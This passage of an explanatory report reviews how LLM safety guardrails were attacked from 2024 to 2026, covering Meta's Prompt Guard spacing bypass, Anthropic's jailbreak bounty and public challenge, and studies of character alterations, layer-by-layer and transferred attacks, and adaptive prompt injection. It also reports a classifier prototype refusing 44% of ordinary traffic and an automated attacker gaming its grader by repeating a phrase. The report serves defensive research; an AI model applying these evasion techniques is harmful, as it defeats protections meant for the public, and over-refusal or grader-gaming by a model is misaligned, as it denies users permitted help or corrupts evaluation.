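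The jump in detection therefore reflects work on false positives and is little evidence of whether the spacing repair works. The evidence for that repair is the tokenizer's rule for deleting spaces. The new 97.5% also can't be compared with the identical figure on the 2024 card, which was measured on a different dataset, at a false-positive rate of 3.9%.

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks while hidden instructions in emails, web pages and similar material try to divert them. Chennabasappa and colleagues ran their guardrails over recorded runs by ten language models. Without a guardrail, 17.6% of the attacks succeeded and the agents completed 47.7% of their tasks. Prompt Guard 2 lowered the attack success rate to 7.5% and task completion to 47.0%. The card's figure of 81.2% comes from a setting that allows a larger loss of completed tasks. Both figures come from static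 tests, and the recordings contained only one style of injection. Chennabasappa and colleagues caution that Prompt Guard alone may not be enough against more varied attacks.

Meta also narrowed the classifier's scope. It dropped the injection label as too broad to be useful, because the classifier couldn't distinguish an out-of-place command from a legitimate one without information about what the user wanted. Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, so it would no longer flag a hidden request to recommend a product, which was the original model card's example of an injection.

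In its paper, Meta leaves these subtler attacks to AlignmentCheck, an experimental guardrail in which a large language model compares an agent's actions with the user's request. Using both guardrails reduced the attack success rate on the recorded runs to 1.75%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed by about a tenth, to 42.7%.

### What open weights gave each side

Open weights let Priyanshu and his colleagues find the weakness without sending any queries to Meta. An outsider with only black-box access could also have found the spacing bypass, since Hosseini and colleagues had put spaces inside insults seven years earlier using only a demonstration website. But the outsider would have needed trial and error, and would have learned less about the cause.

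Openness also helped with the repair, because Robust Intelligence could tell Meta where to look, and any developer could add a cleaning step or retrain the classifier without waiting for a new version. Chennabasappa and colleagues argue that open guardrails let developers share rules and detectors as attacks change, as security teams already do with tools such as Snort, a network intrusion monitor. But openness also let Chester read exactly how the new tokenizer treats spaces.

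But Meta could not repair the copies that people had already downloaded. A company that runs a classifier on its own servers can replace it for every user at once, while each developer who uses an open classifier has to install the new version. In June 2026, more than a year after Prompt Guard 2 appeared, its page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, showed 147,935 downloads in the previous month. The original's page showed 897,744, about six times as many. Downloads are a poor count of users because an automated system may fetch the same model repeatedly. Even so, many developers appear to have stayed with the original, though some of them may remove added spaces before running it.

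## February 2025: Anthropic's public challenge to break its constitutional classifiers

Anthropic kept Claude's classifiers on its own servers, so outsiders could not download and inspect them as Priyanshu and Chester had done with Meta's. The company invited people to attack them, first in a private bounty program and then on a public website open from 3 to 10 February 2025. Four participants passed every level of the public challenge, all in its last two days.

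### From a written list to two classifiers

The method starts with a constitution, a written list of the kinds of content the classifiers should block, such as recipes for mustard gas, and the kinds they should allow, such as recipes for mustard. Sharma and colleagues published a version about chemical weapons. Its forbidden part covers obtaining, making and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, as well as evading the checks on their sale. The allowed part, which is much longer, includes ordinary chemistry, unrelated subjects such as gardening, and harmful requests on other subjects, such as phishing, which these classifiers were not meant to catch.

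A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers in every category, and another model removes any refusals. The developers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless texts that contractors supplied. If a new jailbreak method appears, they can add it to the rewrites and retrain the classifiers.

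The examples of allowed content improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because a classifier that confuses ordinary chemistry with dangerous chemistry needs a higher threshold.

The input classifier is a language model that Anthropic fine-tuned to give its verdict by predicting the next word. Its input is a template that contains the user's whole prompt and an explanation of the task, and ends just before the verdict. The template also includes an instruction to flag any attempt to teach Claude a cipher or private language, regardless of the hidden content, because an answer in code might get past the output classifier.

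For the output classifier, each answer in the training data has a label y, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. After token t the classifier computes a raw value z_t, and a sigmoid function σ turns this into a probability, p_t = σ(z_t). Training minimizes

Σ −[ y · log p_t + (1 − y) · log(1 − p_t) ], summed over all tokens t,

plus a term that rewards the classifier for predicting the text itself. Every position uses the label of the full answer, even when the first few tokens look innocent. If one in five training answers with a certain opening turns out to be harmful, the best score for that opening is 0.2.

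In use, the highest score so far is what counts, because the system can't take back a decision to stop an answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore shifted the training gradually from p_t to the running maximum, using

(1 − ω) · p_t + ω · max(p_1, …, p_t),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Starting with the maximum could have made training unstable, since the classifier would have learned only from the highest-scoring token in each answer.

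A classifier that predicts a verdict in words, as the input classifier does, detected more attacks than one that scores each token. Sharma and colleagues still chose to score each token for outputs because this made it simple to check an answer while the user was reading it. They also tested whether the system stopped answers early enough. In 117 of 10,000 attacks, or about 1.2%, the text a user would have seen before the output classifier stopped the answer was harmful.

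Anthropic tested three versions or deployments of this system, and the results are easy to mix up.

| | Private bounty | Automated test | Public demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Prototype | Updated version | Probably the updated version or a close relative |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attacks | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | 10,000 generated prompts | 339 participants who passed at least one level, about 3,700 hours |
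| Questions | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% | Four full passes, one with a universal jailbreak |

### The private bounty

Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. It received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 as active participants, who had each sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants knew how the system was designed. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. Partial successes and survey answers also earned money, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

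Graders scored each answer against a rubric, a list of key points that a typical answer from a model without safety training would contain. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as such an answer. Participants submitted 113 reports. None succeeded on all ten questions, but nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required the same level of detail as an unguarded model, no report succeeded on more than five questions, though the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

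One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. However, the software around the output classifier had kept sending text to the user, up to 128 tokens, after the classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues attributed the jailbreak's success to this error rather than to the classifier.

Many of the best attacks exploited the grading. Participants described the forbidden subject in vaguer, harmless-sounding terms and asked for long answers, which mentioned many of the rubric's key points without explaining the dangerous procedure. Sharma and colleagues read some of these answers and found them much less useful than their scores suggested. None of the successful attacks used well-known universal jailbreaks such as "God-Mode", which work on unguarded models even when the harmful request is stated openly.

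The prototype refused 44% of normal traffic, which also made the attackers' task harder. Alex Robey, a jailbreak researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who took part in the bounty, said it often refused basic questions about biology and chemistry (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks*, 2025, reprinted from MIT Technology Review). Blocking jailbreaks is much easier for a filter this strict than for one in a working product, so the bounty is weak evidence about the classifiers Anthropic could deploy.

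The 3,000-hour figure comes from the low end of an estimate. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into equal intervals and counted every interval in which a participant sent a query. They chose the interval length whose totals best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. This gave a mean of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They caution that people may overstate their hours, which would make the whole estimate too high.

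### The automated test

To reduce refusals and costs, Sharma and colleagues wrote a new constitution limited to chemical weapons, greatly extended its section on allowed content and trained on more data. They built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet used for the prototype. They generated 10,000 attacks on ten questions by combining published jailbreaks, attacks from internal red teaming, ciphers, translations and rewordings. With only Claude's trained refusals as a defense, 86% of these attacks succeeded. Adding the classifiers reduced this to 4.4%, and no single type of rewriting got answers to all ten questions.

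The classifiers affected ordinary users much less than the prototype had. On 5,000 conversations from normal traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance. People who ask about chemistry would notice the classifiers more. Claude itself refused 3.6% of harmless chemistry requests from WildChat, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a collection of very difficult science questions. The system also needed 23.7% more computing power. An average conversation had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so the classifiers mostly read input.

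The 4.4% comes from a demanding but static test. Some of the attacks used techniques absent from the training data, and others were designed to get around classifiers, but nobody revised a prompt after seeing it fail. Sharma and colleagues had also tuned the thresholds on their jailbreak dataset. This may have made the result look better, but probably only slightly, since they had just two thresholds to adjust and thousands of prompts.

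### Seven days in public

The public demo opened on the day Anthropic announced these results. It offered a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers and had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Participants passed a level when an automated grader judged Claude's answer detailed enough compared with one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the week, so participants could build on what they had learned the day before.

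The demo's first question asked about precautions for handling a nerve agent. Simon Willison, a software developer, gave it to DeepSeek's R1, a rival model, and reported on his weblog that R1 answered confidently and added a disclaimer. Since people could already get an answer elsewhere, at least this level of the demo tested how well the classifiers enforced Anthropic's rules rather than whether they kept the information from people.

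VentureBeat reported on the first day that a bug in the website let some visitors move up through the levels without jailbreaking the model. One of them was a prolific jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator. Like the 128-token error in the bounty, this bug was in the software around the classifiers.

At first the demo had no prizes, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system it says can stop almost all AI jailbreaks* mentions criticism that the company was leaving its security work to volunteers. On 5 February Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Some capable attackers may still have stayed away. Pliny turned the challenge down, according to the description of *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), an episode of the podcast Latent Space.

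Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Valen Tagliabue was the first to pass them all and won the $10,000 prize. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, a team that Anthropic counted as one participant, won the $20,000 prize for the only jailbreak Anthropic accepted as clearly universal. Anthropic called Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak borderline because it needed considerable changes for some questions and he had to supply parts of the answer to the last one. Andres Aldana also passed every level. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, Tagliabue and Aldana each used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic gave Senft-Grupp and Aldana additional prizes, which brought the total to $55,000.

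Anthropic reported that the most successful techniques were ciphers and other encodings, role-play, replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, and prompt injection. In the article that SecurityInfoWatch reprinted, Yuekang Li, who studies jailbreaks at the University of New South Wales, had predicted that ciphers would get past this kind of defence. Anthropic's developers had also expected ciphers and had trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up a code, but some attempts evidently got through.

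Substituted words can get past the output classifier because it is not given the prompt that defines them. This is partly why Anthropic later replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the response together with the prompt.

The automated grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Most participants submitted again, and Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result if the grader had run a second time. Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth, and the number of full passes remained at four.

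### What 925 hours measures

Anthropic estimated that participants had spent about 3,700 hours on the demo and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the model. Dividing the hours by the four full passes gives

3,700 / 4 = 925 hours per full pass,

or 3,700 hours for the one accepted universal jailbreak.

These figures depend on whom Anthropic counted. The 339 participants are only those who passed at least one level, a filter Anthropic used to focus on people with some jailbreaking experience. In all, 13,960 people tried the demo, spending more than 10,000 hours on over 800,000 chats. Counting all of them raises the average to at least 2,500 hours per full pass. The total for the 339 may also be out of date. The Decoder (2025) quotes a 9 February post in which Anthropic researcher Jan Leike gave nearly the same numbers of hours and messages when only one person had passed every level.

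Neither average measures the effort a real attacker would need. The demo lasted seven days, or 168 hours, so no individual can have spent 925 hours on it. People who failed spent most of the hours in the average, and a skilled attacker's own effort wouldn't include that time. Four successes are also too few to give a precise rate. If full passes occurred at random and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for four passes in 3,700 hours would run from about 360 to 3,400 hours per pass. The rate probably wasn't constant, because all four came in the last two days, after participants had spent most of a week learning how the classifiers reacted.

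Finding a jailbreak also takes much more work than using one. Someone who has spent weeks on a universal jailbreak can post it online for others to copy. Once it is shared, the difficulty of finding it does little to protect the service until the developer notices the attack and trains the classifiers to recognize it.

In other ways, the demo made an attacker's work easier. Participants got quick feedback from the grader and had no reason to fear that Anthropic would investigate them or fix a weakness halfway through an attack. An attack on a real product could therefore take either more or less than 925 hours.

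Hours are still useful for comparing tests if uncertainty is taken into account. The prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, and the demo had one in about 3,700 hours. These results could easily have come from equally robust systems, even before allowing for the tests' different questions, graders and participants. If people find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, there is a 44% chance that they will find none in 3,000 hours and a 28% chance that they will find none in 4,720 hours, the bounty's mean estimate.

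### A week of resistance

The Decoder reported that all the security mechanisms were bypassed within six days, in the first full pass of the challenge. A classifier in a product has to hold for months, against far more people than took part in the challenge. The 4.4% from the automated test was an average over fixed attacks, and a poor indication of how soon someone would find a universal jailbreak.

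Before the results were in, Mrinank Sharma, who led the work, had proposed a different measure. In the article that SecurityInfoWatch reprinted, he said the company did not claim the system was bulletproof, and asked, "How much effort would it take to get one of these jailbreaks through?" The classifiers did well by that measure, as only four of the 339 participants (about 1.2%) got through, and they needed most of a week and had help from an automated grader. Meta's Prompt Guard, by contrast, had failed against added spaces alone. Anthropic later wrote that the classifiers "came close" to the goal of preventing universal jailbreaks.

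The demo showed that these classifiers could not prevent universal jailbreaks on their own, which Anthropic had not claimed they could. It also provided decent evidence that they make such jailbreaks rare, though this came from one week and a handful of successes. Whether that is enough protection depends on how quickly a developer can find and fix a weakness, which the demo could not test because Anthropic had deliberately left the classifiers unchanged. Priyanshu, who had found the Prompt Guard bypass, expects attackers and defenders to keep overtaking each other. In Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, he says the biggest risk is that organizations assume their defences are completely effective.

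### Partial jailbreaks

On the day the demo opened, Willison said he was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps in the protection.

Sharma and colleagues wrote in the paper that they were mainly concerned about people without expert training using a language model to carry out a long scientific process. Such people can't tell wrong answers from right ones, and they need help with nearly every step, in the form of specific instructions rather than general knowledge. A universal jailbreak provides that help throughout the process, whereas jailbreaks that work only occasionally leave gaps a novice can't fill.

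They illustrated the argument with a simple model of a process in which every one of N steps has to succeed. A person with full answers completes each step with a probability of 95%. With half the detail, the probability drops to 50%. Sharma and colleagues then assumed that the classifiers would let full answers through 60% of the time and half-detailed ones 40% of the time, based on the best participant in the bounty. The average probability per step is then

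0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77,

so the chance of completing the whole process is 0.95^N without the classifiers and 0.77^N with them. For 50 steps this is about 8% compared with 2 in a million.

The size of the benefit depends almost entirely on the number of steps. For a five-step process, the same formula gives 77% without the classifiers and 27% with them, a much less reassuring difference. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real steps also depend on each other and that a person who fails at one can ask again. An expert who lacks only one or two pieces of information might get everything they need from a partial jailbreak. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for short processes and skilled attackers, while Anthropic's choice makes the most sense when novices attempt long processes.

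In the demo, Tagliabue and Aldana obtained detailed answers to all eight questions by using different jailbreaks for different questions rather than a universal one. Under the contest rules, this was a lesser achievement than Ismailov and Asanova's, but it yielded the same information. Sharma and colleagues had anticipated such combinations in the bounty, so they also added up each participant's successes across reports. By that count, the best result rose from six of ten questions in the bounty to eight of eight in the demo, although the two tests used different standards for an answer.

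Anthropic continued to focus mainly on universal jailbreaks. Its next bounty offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its standing bounty program also distinguishes universal jailbreaks from narrower ones. In 2026 the company published a draft framework for grading jailbreaks by severity.

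## April to October 2025: researchers test many published guardrails at once

Prompt Guard was a single small classifier, and only four people got through every level of Anthropic's demo, so the two cases didn't show how well guardrails work in general. Three research teams published broader tests between April and October 2025. They attacked thirteen published filters (counting versions separately), including products from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and got at least some attacks past each one. The success rates varied widely, as did the advantages the researchers gave the attackers.

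### Six detectors and two kinds of alteration

*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025), released in April, is the preprint of the study in which researchers got past Prompt Guard and five other systems. The researchers work at Lancaster University and at Mindgard, a company with roots there that sells AI security testing. They had full access to five of the filters: Meta's original Prompt Guard, two versions of a classifier from the security firm Protect AI, one from Vijil and one from Nvidia. The sixth, Azure Prompt Shield, runs on Microsoft's servers and gave them only a label for each text.

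Hackett and colleagues altered 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks from public collections. Twelve of their methods changed the characters, for instance by adding accents, lookalike letters or invisible characters, while keeping the text readable to a language model. Eight other methods, taken from earlier research, looked for the words that most influenced a guardrail's classification and replaced or misspelled them until the classification changed. The attack success rate was the share of altered prompts that a guardrail labelled harmless. Changing characters alone weakened nearly every guardrail. The average success rate was above 80% for some combinations of guardrail, method and type of attack, and the highest rates reached 100%. Some guardrails also missed many of the unaltered prompts.

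Mindgard had tested Azure a year earlier. Its *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* reports that Prompt Shield detected 89.03% of a set of unmodified jailbreaks. Four of five character methods, including added spaces, reduced detection by between 78% and 100%. The fifth, which inserted invisible characters, raised it by 12.32%. These percentages must be relative to the starting rate, since a rise of 12.32% takes 89.03% to 100%. A 78% reduction would leave about 20% of the jailbreaks detected. The more sophisticated changes to words reduced detection by only 5% to 13%.

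Azure's worst results came from attacks that alter every prompt by the same rule. These attacks don't have to be adapted to the filter, so Microsoft could have included this kind in a static test.

Mindgard also tested the Azure filter for hateful and other harmful content, and reported 90% accuracy on 1,000 forum posts. Only 109 of the posts were hate speech, so a filter that let everything through would have been 89.1% accurate.

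Microsoft had launched Prompt Shields as a public preview on 28 March 2024 (Zarfati, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*). Mindgard reported the weakness to Microsoft ten weeks later, on 6 June, and *Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield Guardrail Evasion* (Mindgard, 2024) gives 24 June as the date of publication. That was a month before Meta released Prompt Guard with the same weakness to added spaces. Microsoft rated the problem as moderate and, by Mindgard's account, had put stronger protections in place by October 2024.

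Azure Prompt Shield was among the systems that Hackett and colleagues reported bypassing six months later. They may have run some of those tests before the repair, so the result doesn't show that the repair failed. They notified all the affected vendors before publishing.

### A pipeline attacked one layer at a time

Hackett and colleagues tested each filter separately, but large developers combine several. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), first released as a preprint in June 2025, examines such combinations. Most of the team works at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and the UK AI Security Institute funded the study. Outsiders can't inspect the systems around Claude or GPT-5, so the team built its own by adding an input classifier and an output classifier to Qwen3-14B, an open model.

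McKenzie and colleagues compared six classifiers in these roles. To make the comparison fair, they set the thresholds so that every version of the system refused 15% of a set of harmless prompts. They considered that rate too high to be practical for most products, so the test favoured the defence. But the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, because the set included harmless prompts chosen because models often refuse them by mistake.

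They first ran three published attacks that do not adapt to the filters. Each attack tried 40 to 1,000 variations of every request, and succeeded on a request if an automated judge gave the answer to any variation the highest possible marks. Each of the four existing open filters (WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma) failed to stop at least some of these attacks. The best classifier was Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model that the team had given only instructions and a few examples. With it in place, the attack success rate was 0% on ClearHarm, a set of weapons-related requests that have no innocent purpose. ShieldGemma, which Google had fine-tuned from the same base model for filtering, did worse.

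The team then developed an attack that targeted the layers in turn. The best of four versions succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests, but the researchers had developed the attack on a different set of requests, so it was not tailored to the test.

Attacking one layer at a time helps because of how failures add up. Suppose that a random disguise has a 1% chance of getting past each of three layers, and that a disguise for one layer can be combined with disguises for the others. If the attacker learns only whether the whole attempt worked, it takes an average of

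100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 tries.

If the attacker can tell which layer blocked each attempt, the layers can be solved separately, in an average of

100 + 100 + 100 = 300 tries.

The parts of a real attack can work against each other. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, the parts that fooled the classifiers also made it harder for the language model to follow the request, so it gave fewer useful answers than it did to a simpler attack with no filters in place.

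Because of this calculation, McKenzie and colleagues recommend hiding which component blocked a request. Claude Opus 4's programming interface disclosed the component, and with GPT-5 an attacker could work it out from indirect signs over several requests. The researchers recommend making all refusals look alike, for example by having the language model write the refusal even when a classifier made the decision. They also suggest running every request through all the layers, even after one has blocked it, because a quick refusal reveals that an early layer was responsible.

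This would use extra computing power and give honest users less idea why the system refused them. It would also make outside checks harder. Zhang and colleagues could tell the guardrail's refusals from the model's only because the guardrail always refused with the same sentence.

### Weaknesses that carry over to closed systems

An attacker who can't examine a filter may be able to practise on a similar one. This is called transfer, and it worked against an image detector in 2017, when attackers trained a substitute for it.

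Hackett and colleagues tested word-changing attacks on Azure Prompt Shield. These attacks depend on knowing which words most affect the verdict, which is easy to measure when a classifier returns a confidence score but much harder when it returns only a label. So they ranked the words with an open classifier, used that ranking against Azure, and found that it could raise the attack success rate. This probably works because classifiers trained on similar collections of known attacks learn to react to similar words.

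McKenzie and colleagues also developed the filter-fooling parts of an attack entirely on a stand-in, built from a different model, Qwen3, with much simpler instructions than the real target's. The attack then succeeded on 33% of the ClearHarm requests, compared with 71% for the version developed on the target itself. To save time, they had picked the best candidates by trying them on the target's separate components, which a real attacker might not be able to do. The attack also depended on the output classifier receiving the complete answer, so they say it would not work against a classifier that checks an answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does.

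Attackers can also train a stand-in on the target's responses. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports that models trained this way can closely imitate the guardrails of commercial chatbots.

McKenzie and colleagues advise developers not to release their safeguard models or close relatives of them, and to train them on private data, so that attacks are harder to transfer. This conflicts with Meta's argument for open guardrails, which is that developers can inspect and improve them together. Both positions can be right, since an open classifier is useful to people who could not build their own, while a company blocking weapons requests has little reason to give attackers a copy to practise on.

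### Twelve defences against attacks designed for them

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, a team with members at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported adaptive attacks on twelve published defences. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Only four of the twelve defences were separate filters. Three changed the instructions given to the model, three changed its training, and two relied on a test meant to be hidden from the attacker. Prompt injection had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, one of the trained defences, on the AI agent benchmark AgentDojo, but the adaptive attack reached 96%. Jailbreaks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to break off harmful answers. Data Sentinel, one of the hidden-test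 defences, was reported to miss almost no attacks, including some that adapted to it, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case.

The table shows their results for seven defences on AgentDojo, with an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static attack is one standard text from the benchmark. The adaptive attack is a program that could try up to 800 times in each of 80 scenarios. The last column leaves out scenarios where this attack never succeeded.

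| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| MELON (runs the agent a second time and compares) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
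| Prompt Guard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google's filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Prompt Guard, now in its second version, hardly reduced the success of either attack, but in Meta's own test on AgentDojo it had more than halved the attack success rate. The two tests used different language models and perhaps different thresholds, so they don't directly contradict each other, but a defender can't rely on getting the reduction Meta reported.

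PIGuard did best of the filters, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that this protection would remain if developers adjusted the filters to an acceptable false-positive rate.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show how a static test can mislead. Without any defence, the static attack never succeeded, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Any defence added to the model would therefore have had a 0% attack success rate on the static test. The adaptive attack's success rate was still 75% with Prompt Guard and fell to 49% with PIGuard.

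Microsoft announced at its 2025 Build conference that it was adding Spotlighting to Prompt Shields, a commercial product, to help block instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages. Nasr and colleagues tested the published technique in their own setup, so the 99% result doesn't apply to Microsoft's service, which combines Spotlighting with a classifier.

They tested twelve defences but left out systems such as CaMeL, in which an agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the injections would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it can know what to do next.

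### Why people beat the program

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. In each of the 40 challenges, participants tried to write text that would make an agent carry out a harmful action. They could watch what the agent did but did not know which model it was or whether it had a defence. Every challenge was beaten at least once, and participants produced hundreds of successful attacks across the detectors.

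In 29 scenarios, the participants and the program attacked the same defence on the same model. As a group, the participants succeeded in all 29, while the program succeeded in 69%.

Much of that difference comes from the number of people. Up to several hundred participants attempted each scenario, and one success was enough, whereas the program had a single run. Nasr and colleagues found that the program's results varied considerably from run to run, and they expect restarting it would help. The program compares much better with individual people. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program did better than the other two people.

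People, however, are better at finding new approaches. The program needs a score that shows whether it is getting closer to a successful attack. If it learns only that an attempt failed, it searches more or less at random. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model grade every attempt from 1 to 10, but such grades measure progress only roughly. In a related experiment, another automated attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed little about the defence. A person can read the agent's reasoning, guess why it ignored the injection, and think of a more plausible pretext. The program tried many disguises, but Nasr and colleagues noticed none that was entirely new.

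The success rate per submission is misleading and can't be used to estimate how much a filter helps. With Prompt Guard in place, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it, and the rate also rose for four of the other five models. The filter can only block text, so it probably didn't make the attacks stronger. More likely, different people took part in the two versions, or people brought a method from one to the other. Beginners and people who submit at random also lower the average.

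### The attackers' advantages

The attacking program had access to the filters' scores and verdicts, which many products do not reveal. An attacker who hides an injection in a web page also can't normally watch what happens when a stranger's agent reads it. They could practise on their own account with the same product, or on a downloaded copy of the filter, but the attack might then fail if the victim's settings or task were different.

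Keeping a defence's workings secret gave limited protection. When Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, their program succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about how the defence worked, and in 95% with full details. Participants in the competition also beat all the filters without receiving scores from them.

Getting past the four filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of between 21 and 46 tries, which one person could manage in a few hours. McKenzie and colleagues' 71% attack needed far more. It ran 1,024 rounds against the input classifier for each of 20 starting points, with several candidates in every round, so a company that watches for accounts with many blocked requests would have plenty of opportunity to notice. Their attack developed on a stand-in needed only 40 tries per request on the real target. Their preprint, *STACK* (2025), puts the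 computing cost at about $1,000 for the 71% attack and $30 for the one developed on a stand-in, not counting considerable spending on earlier trials.

Both teams chose these conditions on purpose. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how hard it was to break. McKenzie and colleagues argue that a red-teaming exercise with a time limit, like Anthropic's, could severely overestimate security against a capable attacker. But their own test doesn't measure how many of a company's users would put in that much effort.

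### Whether the altered text still works

Hackett and colleagues placed the filters in front of GPT-4o mini and describe the altered prompts as still usable, but acknowledge that this needs more testing. Their success rates, like those in the 2024 test of Prompt Guard, measure only how often text got past the filters.

The other two studies measured whether attacks achieved their goal. McKenzie and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if their judge found the answer to the original request fully specific and convincing. In the AgentDojo tests, software checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's instruction, such as sending a particular email. Nasr and colleagues also checked the successful attacks by hand.

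In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), requests disguised with ciphers, unusual characters or foreign languages drew harmful answers from all seven models tested, while four of the models gave none to the same kind of request in plain form. The measured success rates also depended on the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the overall attack success rate was 40.8% with a judge that followed fixed rules and 18.4% with one that assessed the content.

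### Later tests and a partial exception

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public guardrail models on 1,445 prompts in November. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of prompts from public benchmarks correctly but only 33.8% of new ones. Young suspects that some benchmark prompts had been in the training data. Two other guardrails sometimes wrote harmful content instead of blocking it.

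Tests in 2026 also mostly found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than static ones, but by smaller margins. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, the strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average with Qwen3-4B, while the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. With Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 11.5 percentage points. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use web browsers, now includes an attacker that revises each injection after a failure, and cites Nasr and colleagues as the reason.

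A low score in such a test may still mean that the attack was weak. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that earlier adaptive attacks are hard to compare because few have code that others can run. One that did succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and the researchers' own version succeeded in 6 of 80 with only 25 tries each. In a separate test, the researchers used their strongest attacker. Against the most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 13% of attacks succeeded with 150 tries and 34% with the full budget. That test measured the models' own resistance, without a separate filter.

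*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine setups in which a model had to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a check in ordinary program code, which examined each answer before the user could see it, let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. If the attacks had been independent, this would put the leak rate below about 0.02% at the 95% confidence level. The developer of such a check knows exactly what must not appear in an answer, whereas the developer of a classifier for chemical weapons cannot list every harmful answer.

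Researchers disagree about whether to combine filters. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that improving any single detector brings diminishing returns, and proposes combining detectors that work in unrelated ways, much as Cunningham and colleagues paired a classifier with a probe. But each detector can add false positives, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined.

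Others want to use fixed rules to limit which actions an agent may take. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* described a test for such rules and stated that it was still unknown whether they would withstand a strong adaptive attack.

Nasr and colleagues still consider filters easy to install and useful against opportunistic or unskilled attackers, as a limited part of a larger defence. In its documentation page on *Azure Prompt Shields*, Mozilla.ai cites the study by Hackett and colleagues and likewise advises developers to use the service as one signal among several layers of protection.

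## October and November 2025: OpenAI's Guardrails and language models as judges

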